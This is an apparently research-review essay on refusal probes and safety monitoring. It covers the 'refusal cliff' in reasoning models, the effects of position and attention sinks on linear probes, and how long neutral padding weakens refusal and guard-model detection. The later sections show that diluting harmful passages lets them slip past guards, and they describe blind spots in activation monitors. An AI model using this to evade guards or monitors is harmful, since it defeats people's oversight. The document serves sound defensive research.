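In a reasoning model, thousands of tokens may lie between the request and the answer. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, tracked the refusal signal across these tokens. They trained a linear probe on the last layer's activations at the final token of the marker that closes the reasoning. The positive examples were harmful requests that the model refused, and the negative examples were harmless requests that it answered. With 256 examples, the probe reached over 95% validation accuracy. They then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

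In models with weak safety training, such as versions of Qwen and Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the score rose and then levelled off about as high as in well-aligned models of the same family. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, around the closing marker. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Better-aligned models, including Qwen3-Thinking, had little or no cliff, and in some the score rose towards the end.

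Yin and colleagues interpret the plateau as an intention to refuse, which the model then suppresses. But the probe's training data contained no harmful requests that the model answered, so the probe had no examples that separated refusal from harm. Given what Zhao and colleagues found, a high score in the middle of the reasoning might just mean that the text is about something harmful. The 95% accuracy also applies only to the closing marker, where the training activations came from.

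There is stronger evidence that something suppresses refusal at the end. Yin and colleagues applied the probe separately to each attention head's output at the closing marker and found a small number of heads that lowered the score. Switching off the worst 3% brought harmful answers below 10% in poorly aligned models. Before the intervention, two of the DeepSeek distillations gave harmful answers to 31% and 32% of the requests in JailbreakBench. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also ties refusal in reasoning models to particular attention heads, those that diverge from the reasoning tokens.

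Length seems to have some effect. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short and inserted the closing marker early, the cliff was smaller and the model refused more often. Cutting the text removes content as well as tokens, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two matters. The plots of the whole trace don't separate them either, because they rescaled every trace to run from 0 to 100, so the point marked 50 might be token 200 in one trace and token 3,000 in another.

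### The same place at turn 1 and turn 50

Relative positions such as −1 and −5 are counted back from the reply, while absolute positions are counted from the start of the input. If the first message in a conversation is about lock-picking, the line break before the reply might be token 20. If the same message comes at turn 50, after 49 turns of 600 tokens each, that line break is at about token 29,400, but its relative position is still −1.

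Keeping the relative position fixed rules out several explanations for a change in the reading. At both turns, the token has the same starting vector, comes right after the same template tokens, and is used to predict the first word of a reply. A reading at the last token of the request is less controlled, since one message may end in a question mark and the next in "please". By turn 50, the message itself may also be as bland as "And the next step?", in which case any harmful content is in earlier turns and can affect the reading only through attention.

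The activation at a fixed template position still depends on the earlier text. *Forcing a Letter* tested Llama-3.1 8B on short prompts about hazardous knowledge, written either as open questions or with four answer choices. For questions the model usually refused in open form, the cosine between the activation at position −5 and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12. Adding the answer choices lowered it to about 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts, though the template token was the same. The instruction to reply with a letter made refusal less likely even when it was in the system prompt, before the user's message.

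A conversation can bring in many such instructions, along with a larger number of tokens competing for attention and a higher absolute position, which can itself affect what attention heads compute. (Averaging over all tokens doesn't avoid these problems, since it gives up the landmark and mixes old text with new.)

Each turn has its own template tokens, and because of the causal mask, later turns don't change their activations. A monitor can therefore collect 50 readings over 50 turns, all at the same relative position. It may need the earlier readings to catch a failure that *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better* reports, in which reasoning models can settle on an unsafe stance early in a long dialogue and defend it to the end, while the refusal rate at the final turn looks normal.

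If those 50 readings drift downwards, the cause could be the conversation's content, its length or the tokens' absolute position. To tell these apart, a researcher has to keep the final request and the template unchanged and replace the earlier turns with neutral text of the same length.

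## How position and the first token shape activations

Most current models encode position with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which is designed to make attention scores depend only on how far apart two tokens are. Some information about absolute position still gets into the activations, much of it through the first few tokens of the input. The activations at the line break before the reply can therefore differ between turn 1 and turn 50 because of its position as well as the text before it.

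### Rotary position embedding

RoPE divides each query and key vector into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point in a plane. For a token at position m, it rotates the point (x, y) by an angle φ = mθ:

(x, y) → (x cos φ − y sin φ, x sin φ + y cos φ)

Each pair of entries rotates at its own speed θ, which is base^(−2i/d) radians per token for pair i (counting from 0) in a vector with d entries. With a base of 10,000 and 128 entries, the first pair turns one radian per token, while the last takes about 54,000 tokens to complete a rotation. Models for long inputs often use a larger base, such as 500,000, which slows every pair except the first.

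A dot product depends only on the lengths of two vectors and the angle between them. Rotation leaves the lengths alone. If the query at position m turns by mθ and the key at position n turns by nθ, the angle between them changes by (m − n)θ, which depends only on the distance. Writing R(m) for all the rotations at position m together:

R(m)q · R(n)k = q · R(n − m)k

For a single pair with θ = 0.1 and q = k = (1, 0), a query at position 50 rotates by 5.0 radians and a key at position 47 rotates by 4.7, so their dot product is cos(0.3), or about 0.96. At positions 1,050 and 1,047 the dot product is the same, because the query and key are still three positions apart.

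In exact arithmetic, adding the same constant to every position index in Llama-2 7B would leave attention unchanged, but computers round numbers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Precision Meets Position*, tested this shift without changing the text. With 32-bit numbers, attention stayed the same. It changed slightly with BFloat16, a common 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Most of the change came from attention to the first token, and the error in that token's scores grew as text length increased from 64 to 8,192 tokens.

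### How absolute position gets back in

Even without rounding, absolute position affects activations. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, trace this effect to the softmax and the residual stream.

Suppose that a head's scores depend only on distance and fall steadily, so that a token d places back gets a score of −d/10. A token at position i, counting the first token as 0, can attend to i + 1 tokens, so the denominator of its softmax is

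Zᵢ = exp(0) + exp(−1/10) + … + exp(−i/10)

| Position of the query | Denominator | Weight on the token itself | Weight on the token three places back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.1 | 24.2% | 17.9% |
| 49 | 10.4 | 9.6% | 7.1% |
| Limit for long texts | 10.5 | 9.5% | 7.0% |

The scores are the same in every row, but the weights differ because the causal mask gives early tokens fewer others to attend to. This effect is nearly gone by position 49. It would last longer in a head whose scores fall more slowly. If all scores were equal, the softmax denominator would keep growing with position and the weight on each token would keep shrinking.

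The residual stream carries position because the causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself. The first token's activation at every layer therefore depends only on its own starting vector, and many models put a fixed start token there. Ruscio and colleagues ran eight prompts with the same start token through Llama-3.2 3B and Mistral 7B and found that its activation did not vary between prompts. Later tokens attend to this constant vector in different amounts. A token that gives it 24% of its attention takes in more of it than one that gives it 5%, so the amount can serve as a rough marker of position.

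### How much position leaks in

To measure the leakage, Ruscio and colleagues used 64 Wikipedia excerpts of 256 tokens each. For each attention head, they first predicted the pre-softmax scores from distance alone, fitting a separate value for each distance. They then added the absolute positions of the query and key as predictors and measured how much more of the variance this explained, so a leakage of 0.01 means an additional 1%.

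They also removed the causal mask, so every token attended to all 256 tokens and every denominator had the same number of terms. They attribute the remaining leakage to the residual stream.

| | Llama-3.2 3B | Qwen-2.5 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean leakage over all heads | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| Leakage at positions 0–4 | 0.296 | 0.254 | 0.313 |
| Leakage at positions 25–49 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
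| Leakage at positions 200–255 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Residual stream's share, overall | 35% | 9% | 12% |
| Residual stream's share, positions 0–4 | 39% | 20% | 51% |
| Residual stream's share, averaged by layer | 62% | 21% | 66% |

Almost all the leakage is in the first 25 tokens. Random tokens produced about as much of it as natural text, so content isn't the cause. The split between softmax and residual stream is much less certain, since Mistral's figure ranges from 12% to 66% depending on the averaging method. The split itself is also problematic because the study measured scores before the softmax, where a head's own denominator has had no effect yet. Whatever the mask contributed must have come from earlier layers, through the activations. This makes little difference for a probe, which reads the activations either way.

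Replacing the start token's vector with a random token's vector cut the residual-stream part at positions 0–4 by 40% in Llama-3.2 3B. But this test also ran without the causal mask, so the first token could attend to later text and its activation was no longer fixed. The 40% figure is therefore only a rough guide to normal use.

The texts were short. In a further test on Llama-3.2 1B, with lengths from 56 to 768 tokens, leakage stayed level up to 80 tokens and then fell roughly with the square root of the length. This is mildly reassuring for long conversations, but 768 tokens is only about the length of one long reply, and the test measured attention scores rather than how far a refusal reading moves.

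### Positional vectors

A more direct approach is to look for position in the activations themselves. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, averaged the activations at each position over about 32,000 texts. The average for position t is its positional vector pₜ, and what is left over for a particular text is c:

h = pₜ + c

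Since pₜ is the average, c averages to zero at every position. The positional vector contains everything typical of a position, including the effect of the t tokens of ordinary text before it, so it mixes absolute position with context length.

Dong and colleagues worked mainly with versions of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, trained on inputs of 2,048 tokens. After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had distinct positional vectors. By the seventh layer, every position had its own. To find out where these came from, they altered the early tokens inside attention and measured the positional vectors of tokens after the 256th. These are the results for the version with RoPE:

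| Change | Cosine of later positional vectors with the originals |
|---|---|
| Remove the positional vectors of tokens 1–4 | 0.85 |
| Remove only what distinguishes tokens 1–4 from an average position | 0.17 |
| Remove the text-specific part c of tokens 1–4 | 0.997 |
| Remove the positional vectors of tokens 4–256 | 0.99 |

Making the first four tokens resemble average tokens did more damage than deleting their positional vectors, and it also made the model's predictions much worse. The content of the first tokens hardly mattered. Later tokens evidently get their positional information from the first few.

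The anchors stop working past the length a model was trained on. When Dong and colleagues gave the RoPE model 4,096 tokens, twice its training length, the positional vectors moved away from any it had produced in training. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from about 10 to over 1,000. Developers therefore use context-extension methods such as Dynamic NTK, which slows RoPE's rotations as the input grows. This fixed most of the problem, but it also stretched the positional vectors. When the window was doubled, they changed 2.05 times more slowly from token to token, so token 4,000 had a vector much like that of token 1,950 in the original model, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. When the window was quadrupled, the similarity was 0.96 and predictions got a little worse.

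This comes closest to testing how context extension affects a probe. No published work seems to compare refusal readings in one model before and after extension. If other models behave like the small model, a probe fitted before extension would afterwards receive positional vectors similar to those it was fitted on, but at different positions.

Huber, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Short Data, Long Context*, repeated a block of 2,048 tokens 64 times, making about 131,000 tokens, and compared the activations of the same token in each copy. The activations were nearly identical in early layers and grew less alike with every layer, but the differences did not increase steadily with the distance between copies. The ten most likely next tokens stayed largely the same, with some changes in order and probability.

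Huber and colleagues attribute the differences to RoPE, but this explanation is incomplete. If the blocks could not attend to one another, as they state, then distances within a block are the same in every copy, and RoPE computed without rounding error would give identical activations. The differences could come from rounding errors of the kind Wang and colleagues found, or from another part of the model that depends on position. If the blocks could in fact attend to one another, later copies had more text before them, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of position. The experiment used a single input and tested nothing related to safety, but it shows that copies of the same text 100,000 tokens apart can produce different activations while the model's predictions stay much the same.

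### From the first token to the attention sink

The first token's activation is also unusually large. In Llama-3.2 3B, Ruscio and colleagues found that it has a length of 1.1 at the start, 20 after the first layer, and about 594 from layer 5 to layer 20, which is roughly 14 times the length of a typical token's activation. Nearly all of this length comes from extremely large values in a few dimensions, called massive activations. The first token is also usually an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of the text's content.

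Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how one leads to the other in the Llama and Qwen families. Since the first token attends only to itself, attention in the early layers applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. This map pushes the token's activation towards a trigger direction s.

An early feed-forward block then amplifies it. Blocks of this type multiply two projections of their input, so the output can grow with the square of the input. For the few dimensions involved, the output is approximately

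λ(s·h)²

where h is the normalised input and λ is very large. A token that lies twice as far along s gets four times the output, and most tokens hardly lie along s at all. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found the same sudden jump in layer 7 of Qwen3 4B, and Sun and colleagues place it in the seventh layer of Qwen3 8B. The residual stream carries the large values forward until one or a few blocks near the end of the network add nearly equal values of the opposite sign and cancel them.

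Normalisation turns the large values into a sink. Before each attention block, the model rescales every activation to a standard length:

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / |h|

For example, the activations (1000, 500, 3, −2) and (1000, 500, −4, 1) both become (1.8, 0.9, 0.0, 0.0) after rescaling, to one decimal place, so the difference between them nearly disappears. The token's key is therefore nearly the same in every prompt, and many heads learn queries that match this key better than any other. Shi and colleagues found that sinks appear in the layer right after the jump.

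Full stops and line breaks can go through a similar process. Their starting vectors line up with the scaling weights of the normalisation step, which makes them unusually large when they enter attention. In several early heads, each of these tokens therefore attends mostly to itself, much as the first token must because of the mask. The same fixed map then pushes it towards s, and the feed-forward block amplifies it.

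However, sinks do not require massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with different normalisation. An extra normalisation step after each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but the share of heads with a sink fell only from 46% to 45%.

Heads seem to put surplus attention on the sink. Softmax weights must add up to one, so a head's weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. This matters for systems that drop the oldest text from a long conversation. Xiao and colleagues found that a streaming model breaks down when the first tokens fall out of its memory, and that keeping just four of them prevents this (recounted in Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*).

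### The start token or the first position

Ruscio and colleagues conclude that the attention sink is tied to the start token, not to whichever token comes first. When they moved the start token to position 8 in Llama-3.2 1B, the strongest head gave position 8 an average of 92% of its attention. When they put an uncommon token at position 0 instead, no head gave that position more than 5%. In the first test, however, the ordinary token now at position 0 still received 59%. In Mistral, the upper limit they report for the replacement token is 40%, which is higher than the 27% they measured for the normal start token, so this result cannot show that the sink disappeared.

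In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) swapped the start token with the 16th token in texts of 64 tokens. They counted the heads that give a position more than 30% of their attention on average.

| Model | First position, normal text | First position after the swap | 16th position after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 93% | 92% | 76% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 99% | 89% | 43% |
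| Mistral 7B | 98% | 17% | 64% |

In the two Llama models, the first position remains a sink almost regardless of which token is there, but in Mistral the start token matters more. Sun and colleagues found a pattern similar to the Llama one for massive activations. In seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98% of vocabulary items produced massive activations at position 0, but the same items rarely did so at other positions.

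Differences in training probably explain much of this. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) compared models trained with the start token always first and models trained without one. In the first group, removing the start token after training also removed the attention sink. In the second, a slightly weaker sink formed at whatever token came first. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that omitting the start token eliminates massive activations in Gemma 7B and two Gemma 2 models, and shrinks them in Gemma 3. Anyone who compares refusal readings across prompts therefore has to check that the software adds the start token every time.

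Kiya and colleagues also tested why an attention sink forms at the first position. Changing the RoPE index of the first token's key made little difference in most of their five models. But when they forced the 16th token to attend only to itself, a sink formed there in all five, though only weakly in Mistral. So the cause seems to be the causal mask, which lets the first token attend only to itself.

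### What a sink token can carry

The token that receives so much attention does not seem to hold a summary of the text. Ruscio and colleagues trained probes to identify which of four topics a text was about. At the positions with the most attention, the probes were right 22% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. They were right 42% of the time at the best positions, which received less than 1% of attention.

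In models with a start token, later text cannot affect the first token's activation, so no experiment was needed to show that it doesn't depend on the topic. The probe for this token in Llama scored 31%, but this must be noise, since the activation is identical for every text. With only 64 texts, the 42% is also weaker evidence than it seems. The conclusion still holds, and it means that a start token can't contain any trace of a harmful request that comes after it.

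Attention heads can carry the first token's identity to later tokens. Qwen-2.5 has no separate start token, and in two of its heads, the identity of the first word accounted for 91% and 86% of the variation in the main component of the head's output at a later token. This matters little in chat use because the chat template normally begins with the same marker.

*BOS Summary* (2026) writes a summary of the prompt into the start token's activation while the model processes the prompt. Later layers then attend less to the start token and more to the words of the prompt. This fits Sun and colleagues' account, in which the attention sink depends on the start token being nearly constant.

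### Models designed to avoid sinks

Some newer models have a gate that lets an attention head output almost nothing without relying as much on a sink. The gate multiplies each entry of the head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, it cut average attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and developers have since built it into Qwen3-Next. Kim, Shin and Park (2026) found in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* that the gate weakens some patterns across tokens more than others. In a gated Qwen model with a billion parameters, patterns that matched the sink kept 74% of their strength, while other patterns kept 95%.

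In September 2026, Rizwan and colleagues asked whether this works at a million tokens. The published measurements for gated attention stop at 128,000 tokens. Kimi K3, a model with a million-token window, combines gates with layers that use a fixed-size memory instead of ordinary attention, and it has no position encoding. Its developers published benchmark scores but no figures on attention sinks.

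Rizwan and colleagues trained models of about a million parameters on texts of 96 tokens and tested them on up to 768. They did not test Kimi K3. In an ordinary model trained to predict every token, the first token received 31.6% of attention. When they trained the same model to produce only the final answer, the first token received 4.9%, and the model answered equally well. The difference came from training. Sun and colleagues saw something similar at a larger scale. When they trained only on predictions more than 2,048 tokens into a text, the share of heads with an attention sink fell from 46% to 1.2%.

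The gate lowered attention to the first token only from 31.6% to 26.1%, which is inconclusive because this share ranged from 9% to 46% across three training runs of the ungated model. The gates also stayed mostly open, with an average value of 0.69, compared with 0.12 in the large models where they work. But they halved the largest activations. So a model can lose its massive activations and keep its attention sinks, and the question about million-token contexts is still open.

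Whether an attention sink appears to weaken or strengthen with context length also depends on the measure. In the ungated model, the first token's share of attention fell from 31.6% at 96 tokens to 12.6% at 768, but it rose from 30 to 97 times the share it would receive under an even split.

### Consequences for probes

Some probes average over many tokens, so a single token with an extreme activation can distort their scores. Suppose ordinary tokens have a linear score w·h of 1 and the start token has a score of 28. The average is 2.35 over 20 tokens and 1.01 over 2,000. A threshold of 1.5 set on short prompts would flag every 20-token prompt and no 2,000-token prompt, although the ordinary tokens score the same in both. This is an inference from the size of the activations, and no study of safety probes seems to have measured it.

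Probe design can limit the effect of extreme activations. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) applies its probes only to a chosen set of tokens, which makes it easy to leave out the start token. Full stops and line breaks inside a conversation are harder to exclude. Scaling each token's score to between 0 and 1 before averaging also helps, because one token among n can then change the average by at most 1/n. Probes that learn how much weight to give each token may be more affected, because an extreme activation can also get an extreme weight.

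Another option is to read activations after normalisation. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested safety probes at several points inside the layers of Gemma-2 9B. Accuracy was above 96% at every point, and was highest and most stable after a normalisation step. This fits the idea that normalisation reduces extreme values. But the other points tested were the outputs of attention and of the MLP, so the result doesn't show that massive activations made the probes less stable there.

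A probe that reads only the last token before the reply avoids the averaging problem, unless that token is a sink. In Llama-3, that token is a line break, a kind of token that can develop massive activations. The refusal direction separates prompts well at such tokens, so their activations can't be nearly constant in short prompts. It is unknown whether this is still true after fifty turns.

In principle, adding a refusal vector at every token hardly changes the direction of the first token's activation, because that activation is so long. A vector of length 10 can turn a typical activation of length 42 by up to 14 degrees, but a first-token activation of length 594 by only 1 degree.

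The positional vector is a problem for every linear probe, whichever token it reads. Putting h = pₜ + c into the probe's score before the final squeeze gives

w·h + b = w·pₜ + w·c + b

The term w·pₜ is the same for every text at a given position. If it is lower at a position late in a conversation, all scores there drop by the same amount, so a fixed threshold misses more harmful requests even though the AUROC at that position stays the same. Pooling scores from different positions could also lower the AUROC.

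The refusal direction can also include positional information. If the refused prompts in a training set are longer on average than the answered ones, their positional vectors differ, and the difference of means includes that gap, so the direction would partly reflect prompt length. Removing the positional component afterwards may be difficult. When Ruscio and colleagues erased the single direction that best predicted position, leakage into attention scores fell by only 3%.

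These effects of the positional vector are also inferred. The closest measurement on safety probes is in *Before the Last Token* (2026), which applied one fixed probe to every token of a prompt. In some jailbreaks that the probe missed at the last token, it found clear signs of harm at earlier tokens. Simply pooling the scores of all tokens did not produce a usable detector. The probe's score depends heavily on which token it is applied to, but each token also has different text before it, so the result doesn't isolate w·pₜ.

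A developer could easily measure that term by running a refusal probe over a few thousand harmless documents and plotting the average score against position. Because c averages to zero at every position, the average linear score over many ordinary texts at position t is exactly w·pₜ + b. The developer could then subtract this curve from the probe's scores. Nobody seems to have published such a curve for a refusal probe. Adding a constant to every RoPE index, as Wang and colleagues did, could also separate position from length, because it changes a token's position without adding text.

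## What a longer context does to refusal when the added text is neutral

To separate the effect of length from that of content, researchers pad a harmful request with text unrelated to safety, such as encyclopedia articles or novels. The padding gives the model no new reason to accept or refuse the request, but every added token competes for attention, so the tokens before the reply may carry less information about the request.

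### How attention thins out

Suppose that a head gives one token of the request a score D higher than the scores of n other tokens, which all have the same score s. The softmax weight on that token is

exp(s + D) / (exp(s + D) + n·exp(s)) = exp(D) / (exp(D) + n)

With D = 8, exp(D) is about 2,981, and the weight falls quickly once n is larger than that:

| Other tokens (n) | Weight when D = 8 | D needed for a weight of 0.75 |
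|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 10.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 12.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 14.9 |

The last column grows slowly. Each tenfold increase in length requires only another 2.3 in the score, because ln 10 is about 2.3.

A request normally contains more than one relevant token. If k relevant tokens each score D higher than the n other tokens, their combined attention weight is k·exp(D) / (k·exp(D) + n). With D = 8, twenty relevant tokens get 98% of the attention among 1,000 others and 37% among 100,000. For a given D, only the ratio of k to n matters, so the relevant tokens' share would stay the same if k and n both grew a hundredfold.

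Two papers also prove general results about entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention. An even spread over m tokens has an entropy of ln m. *LM-Infinite* (2023) proves that if all scores lie between −B and B, the entropy over n tokens is at least ln n − 2B. With B = 4, the entropy at 100,000 tokens is at least 3.5, equal to that of an even spread over 33 tokens. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that with bounded scores the entropy approaches ln n as the text grows. Entmax, an alternative to softmax that can give tokens a weight of exactly zero, need not spread attention out in this way.

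These proofs apply in the limit of very long texts and don't establish how large a trained model's scores can get. Going from 1,000 to a million tokens raises the required D by only 6.9, an increase that an attention head may well be able to produce.

*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that spreading attention over more tokens doesn't always change a layer's output, partly because of normalisation. If the padding's value vectors average to roughly zero, the head's output shrinks from 0.75v to 0.03v but keeps its direction, and normalising that output alone would restore its length. But normalisation in the residual stream rescales the sum of everything the layers have added, so it can't restore one head's share. The projection onto the refusal direction should therefore still fall if it depends on that head.

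### What trained heads do about it

A head can counter thinning by widening the differences between its scores. Multiplying every score by 1.58 raises D from 8 to 12.6, enough to keep a weight of 0.75 among 100,000 tokens. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) uses a separate multiplier for each head in a model without position encoding. With the context extended to 8,000 tokens, most heads had about the same attention entropy at every position.

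Training on longer texts seems to sharpen attention without such a multiplier. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026), models trained on longer sequences had lower attention entropy at every test length. In some heads, attention may thin very little. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) describes heads whose entropy always stays below a tiny value such as 0.00001, so nearly all their attention goes to a single token. However, that token may be an attention sink that contains nothing about the request.

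The best measurements come from guard models, separate models that label text as safe or unsafe. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) placed harmful passages in filtered Wikipedia text and measured the attention each passage received from the last input token, where the guard makes its decision, averaged over all heads and layers. As the input grew 128-fold, from 256 to 32,768 words, attention to the passage fell only 3.0-fold to 5.1-fold across six guards. It would have fallen about 128-fold if every token had received the same score.

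At the shortest length, 5% of the attention heads accounted for 28% to 52% of the attention to the harmful passage. The heads whose attention stayed concentrated on the passage at every length were mostly in layers 40% to 70% of the way through the network.

Chat models may keep less attention on the harmful passage than guard models do. Llama Guard 3 and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B come from the same base model. At 32,768 words, the 5% of Llama Guard 3's attention heads most focused on the passage gave it 9.4% of their attention on average, compared with 1.8% for the corresponding heads in the chat model. In the other five guard models, these heads also gave the passage more of their attention than those in the comparison models did.

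The attention heads that matter for refusal are those that write the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues found eight in Qwen 1.8B that normally attend to the harmful request. Nobody seems to have measured how these heads' attention changes as the neutral text gets longer.

### Dilution and length in guard models

Padding changes two things at once, because it makes the input longer and makes the harmful passage a smaller share of it. Chen and colleagues separated them with a second set of inputs that repeated the harmful passage until it filled the whole length. They tested 15 guards, counting strict and loose settings separately. These are the average shares of harmful inputs that the guards caught:

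| Input | 256 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| One harmful passage in Wikipedia text | 76% | 25% |
| The same passage repeated throughout | 85% | 68% |

Most of the loss therefore comes from dilution. The guards' miss rate also rose by 18 percentage points as the repeated passage grew longer, which dilution can't explain. Chen and colleagues suggest context window limits and positions beyond the training range as causes. The repeated version doesn't test length alone, though, because a thousand copies of a threat are also unusual text and give more evidence of harm than one copy.

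Results varied widely between guards. WildGuard's detection rate fell from 86% to 0.1%, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's fell from 84% to 69%. Accuracy on safe inputs hardly changed on average, so most guards hadn't simply stopped working. A few did produce unreadable answers, including WildGuard in 40% of cases at the longest context length.

Other kinds of padding also weakened the six guards that Chen and colleagues examined more closely. The share of harmful inputs they caught fell by 41 percentage points with real chat logs, 35 with program code and 33 with Chinese text. It fell by about 50 points on average in the main test, which used English Wikipedia articles. In that test, guards did slightly better when the padding was on the same topic as the harmful passage, so the subject of harmless padding can also change its effect.

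Two interventions test whether guards miss harmful passages because attention to them is spread too thin. On inputs of 8,192 words or more, the six guards caught 47.8% of harmful passages. When Chen and colleagues hid the padding, detection rose to 70.2%. Hiding the passage and showing an equal amount of padding instead lowered detection to 24.0%, so shortening the input doesn't help by itself. In the second intervention, they left all the text visible and multiplied the attention from the last token to the passage by eight, but only in the 5% of heads that focus on the passage. This raised detection by 6.4 percentage points, while the same change in random heads had almost no effect. Thin attention at the last token is therefore one cause, but correcting it in these heads recovers less than a third of what hiding the padding does. Some of the remaining loss may happen earlier, as tokens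 between the passage and the end take in information from the padding.

A guard has a harder task than a chat model that answers the latest message, because a harmful passage can be anywhere in the input, while a user's request usually comes right before the reply. In these tests, the guards' detection rate for 256-word prompts was 7 points higher when the passage was at the start or end than when it was in the middle. For 16,384-word prompts, the gap was 31 points. At 32,768 words, detection at the very end also dropped sharply.

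### Harmful requests inside books and documents

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, include a useful control for chat models. They inserted 100 explicit harmful requests, one at a time, at random places in text from old books. Every input ended with the same neutral instruction to describe the complete procedure on the basis of the inserted facts. A judge model then scored each response from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of responses that scored below 5, which means that they did not fully carry out the harmful request:

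| Model | No book text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 96 | 92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 91 | 91 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 55 |
| Average of 15 models | 100 | 96 | 95 |

Most of the models stayed safe, so a long neutral context doesn't always weaken refusal. Gemini 3 Flash was a clear exception. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

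The figures may overstate how often the models refused, because a model that never found the request in the book also counts as safe. Fu and colleagues checked this with harmless requests. GPT-oss-20b found and reproduced them correctly 95% of the time without book text but only 75% at 64,000 tokens. Its 99% safety score at that length could therefore include many cases where it missed the request. Missed requests can't explain Gemini 3 Flash's result, since they would have made the model look safer.

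Earlier benchmarks reported much worse results, but they didn't use neutral text. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) paired risky instructions with web documents on the same subject, averaging 5,424 words, and compared each of 16 models with and without the document. Llama-3.1 8B gave safe responses to 74.2% of the instructions alone and 13.4% of those with a document. The figures for Claude 3.5 Haiku were 89.9% and 77.7%.

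Part of this drop comes from the scoring. A model had to respond safely only once without a document, but twice with one, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after. If the two responses were independent and each was as safe as without a document, Claude 3.5 Haiku would have scored 0.899², or 81%, which is close to its actual score. Llama would have scored 55%, so most of its drop doesn't come from the scoring. But the documents add relevant material as well as length, and Lu and colleagues conclude that both increase the risk.

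In a separate project also called *LongSafety*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models on general long-context tasks together with short safety examples. This improved safety in long contexts less than using long safety examples did. To rule out differences in the tasks, they used the same questions and answers in both versions and removed the long text from one. Safety learned in short prompts therefore didn't transfer completely to long ones, at least in their multiple-choice test with models from 2024 and early 2025.

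### Agents with padded tasks

Agents are models that carry out tasks by calling tools, such as a web search or a program that posts messages. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, padded tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks with simulated tools. They used the easiest version of each task, which names the first tool to call and gives step-by-step instructions, so that lack of skill would not limit the results. They compared four kinds of padding:

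- random tokens
- fiction unrelated to the task
- Wikipedia articles and textbook passages related to the type of harm
- other AgentHarm tasks, with an instruction to ignore them

Fiction comes closest to neutral text. The other tasks are clearly not neutral, since some of them are harmful. The refusal rates in the main results come from random tokens placed after the task, in amounts of up to 200,000 tokens:

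| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | From about 5% to about 40% | From 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | From about 80% to 10% or 40% | Down to 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Slight fall, then a jump near its context limit | Down 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Very high throughout | Not tested beyond 10,000 tokens |

Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell to about 10% at 200,000 tokens according to the paper's abstract, but the results section describes the rate as halving, which would put it at about 40%. Either way it fell, whereas GPT-4.1-nano's rose.

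Neither change is good evidence about refusal on its own, because both models also got much worse at harmless tasks. Grok 4 Fast refused less but could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so it didn't become more useful for harmful ones. GPT-4.1-nano may have refused more because it could no longer follow the task. At 800,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano refused less than at 200,000, while its performance kept falling. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that something other than safety training triggers some of the refusals. They accessed the models through outside providers, whose own safety filters may have influenced the results.

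In longer contexts, agents also made a larger share of their refusals after calling some tools instead of immediately, especially with Grok 4 Fast. A monitor that reads activations only before the first reply may miss these late refusals, because the agent may show no sign of refusal at that point.

GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast also lost performance on harmful tasks more slowly when the padding came before the task than when it came after. The number of tokens is the same, so the simple thinning formula predicts no difference at the last token. But the task is farther from the last token when the padding follows it, and Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that models have had little practice at attending across such long gaps. The causal mask also implies that padding after the task leaves the task's own activations unchanged, so any damage must come from how later tokens use them. Padding before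 the task can change those activations as well.

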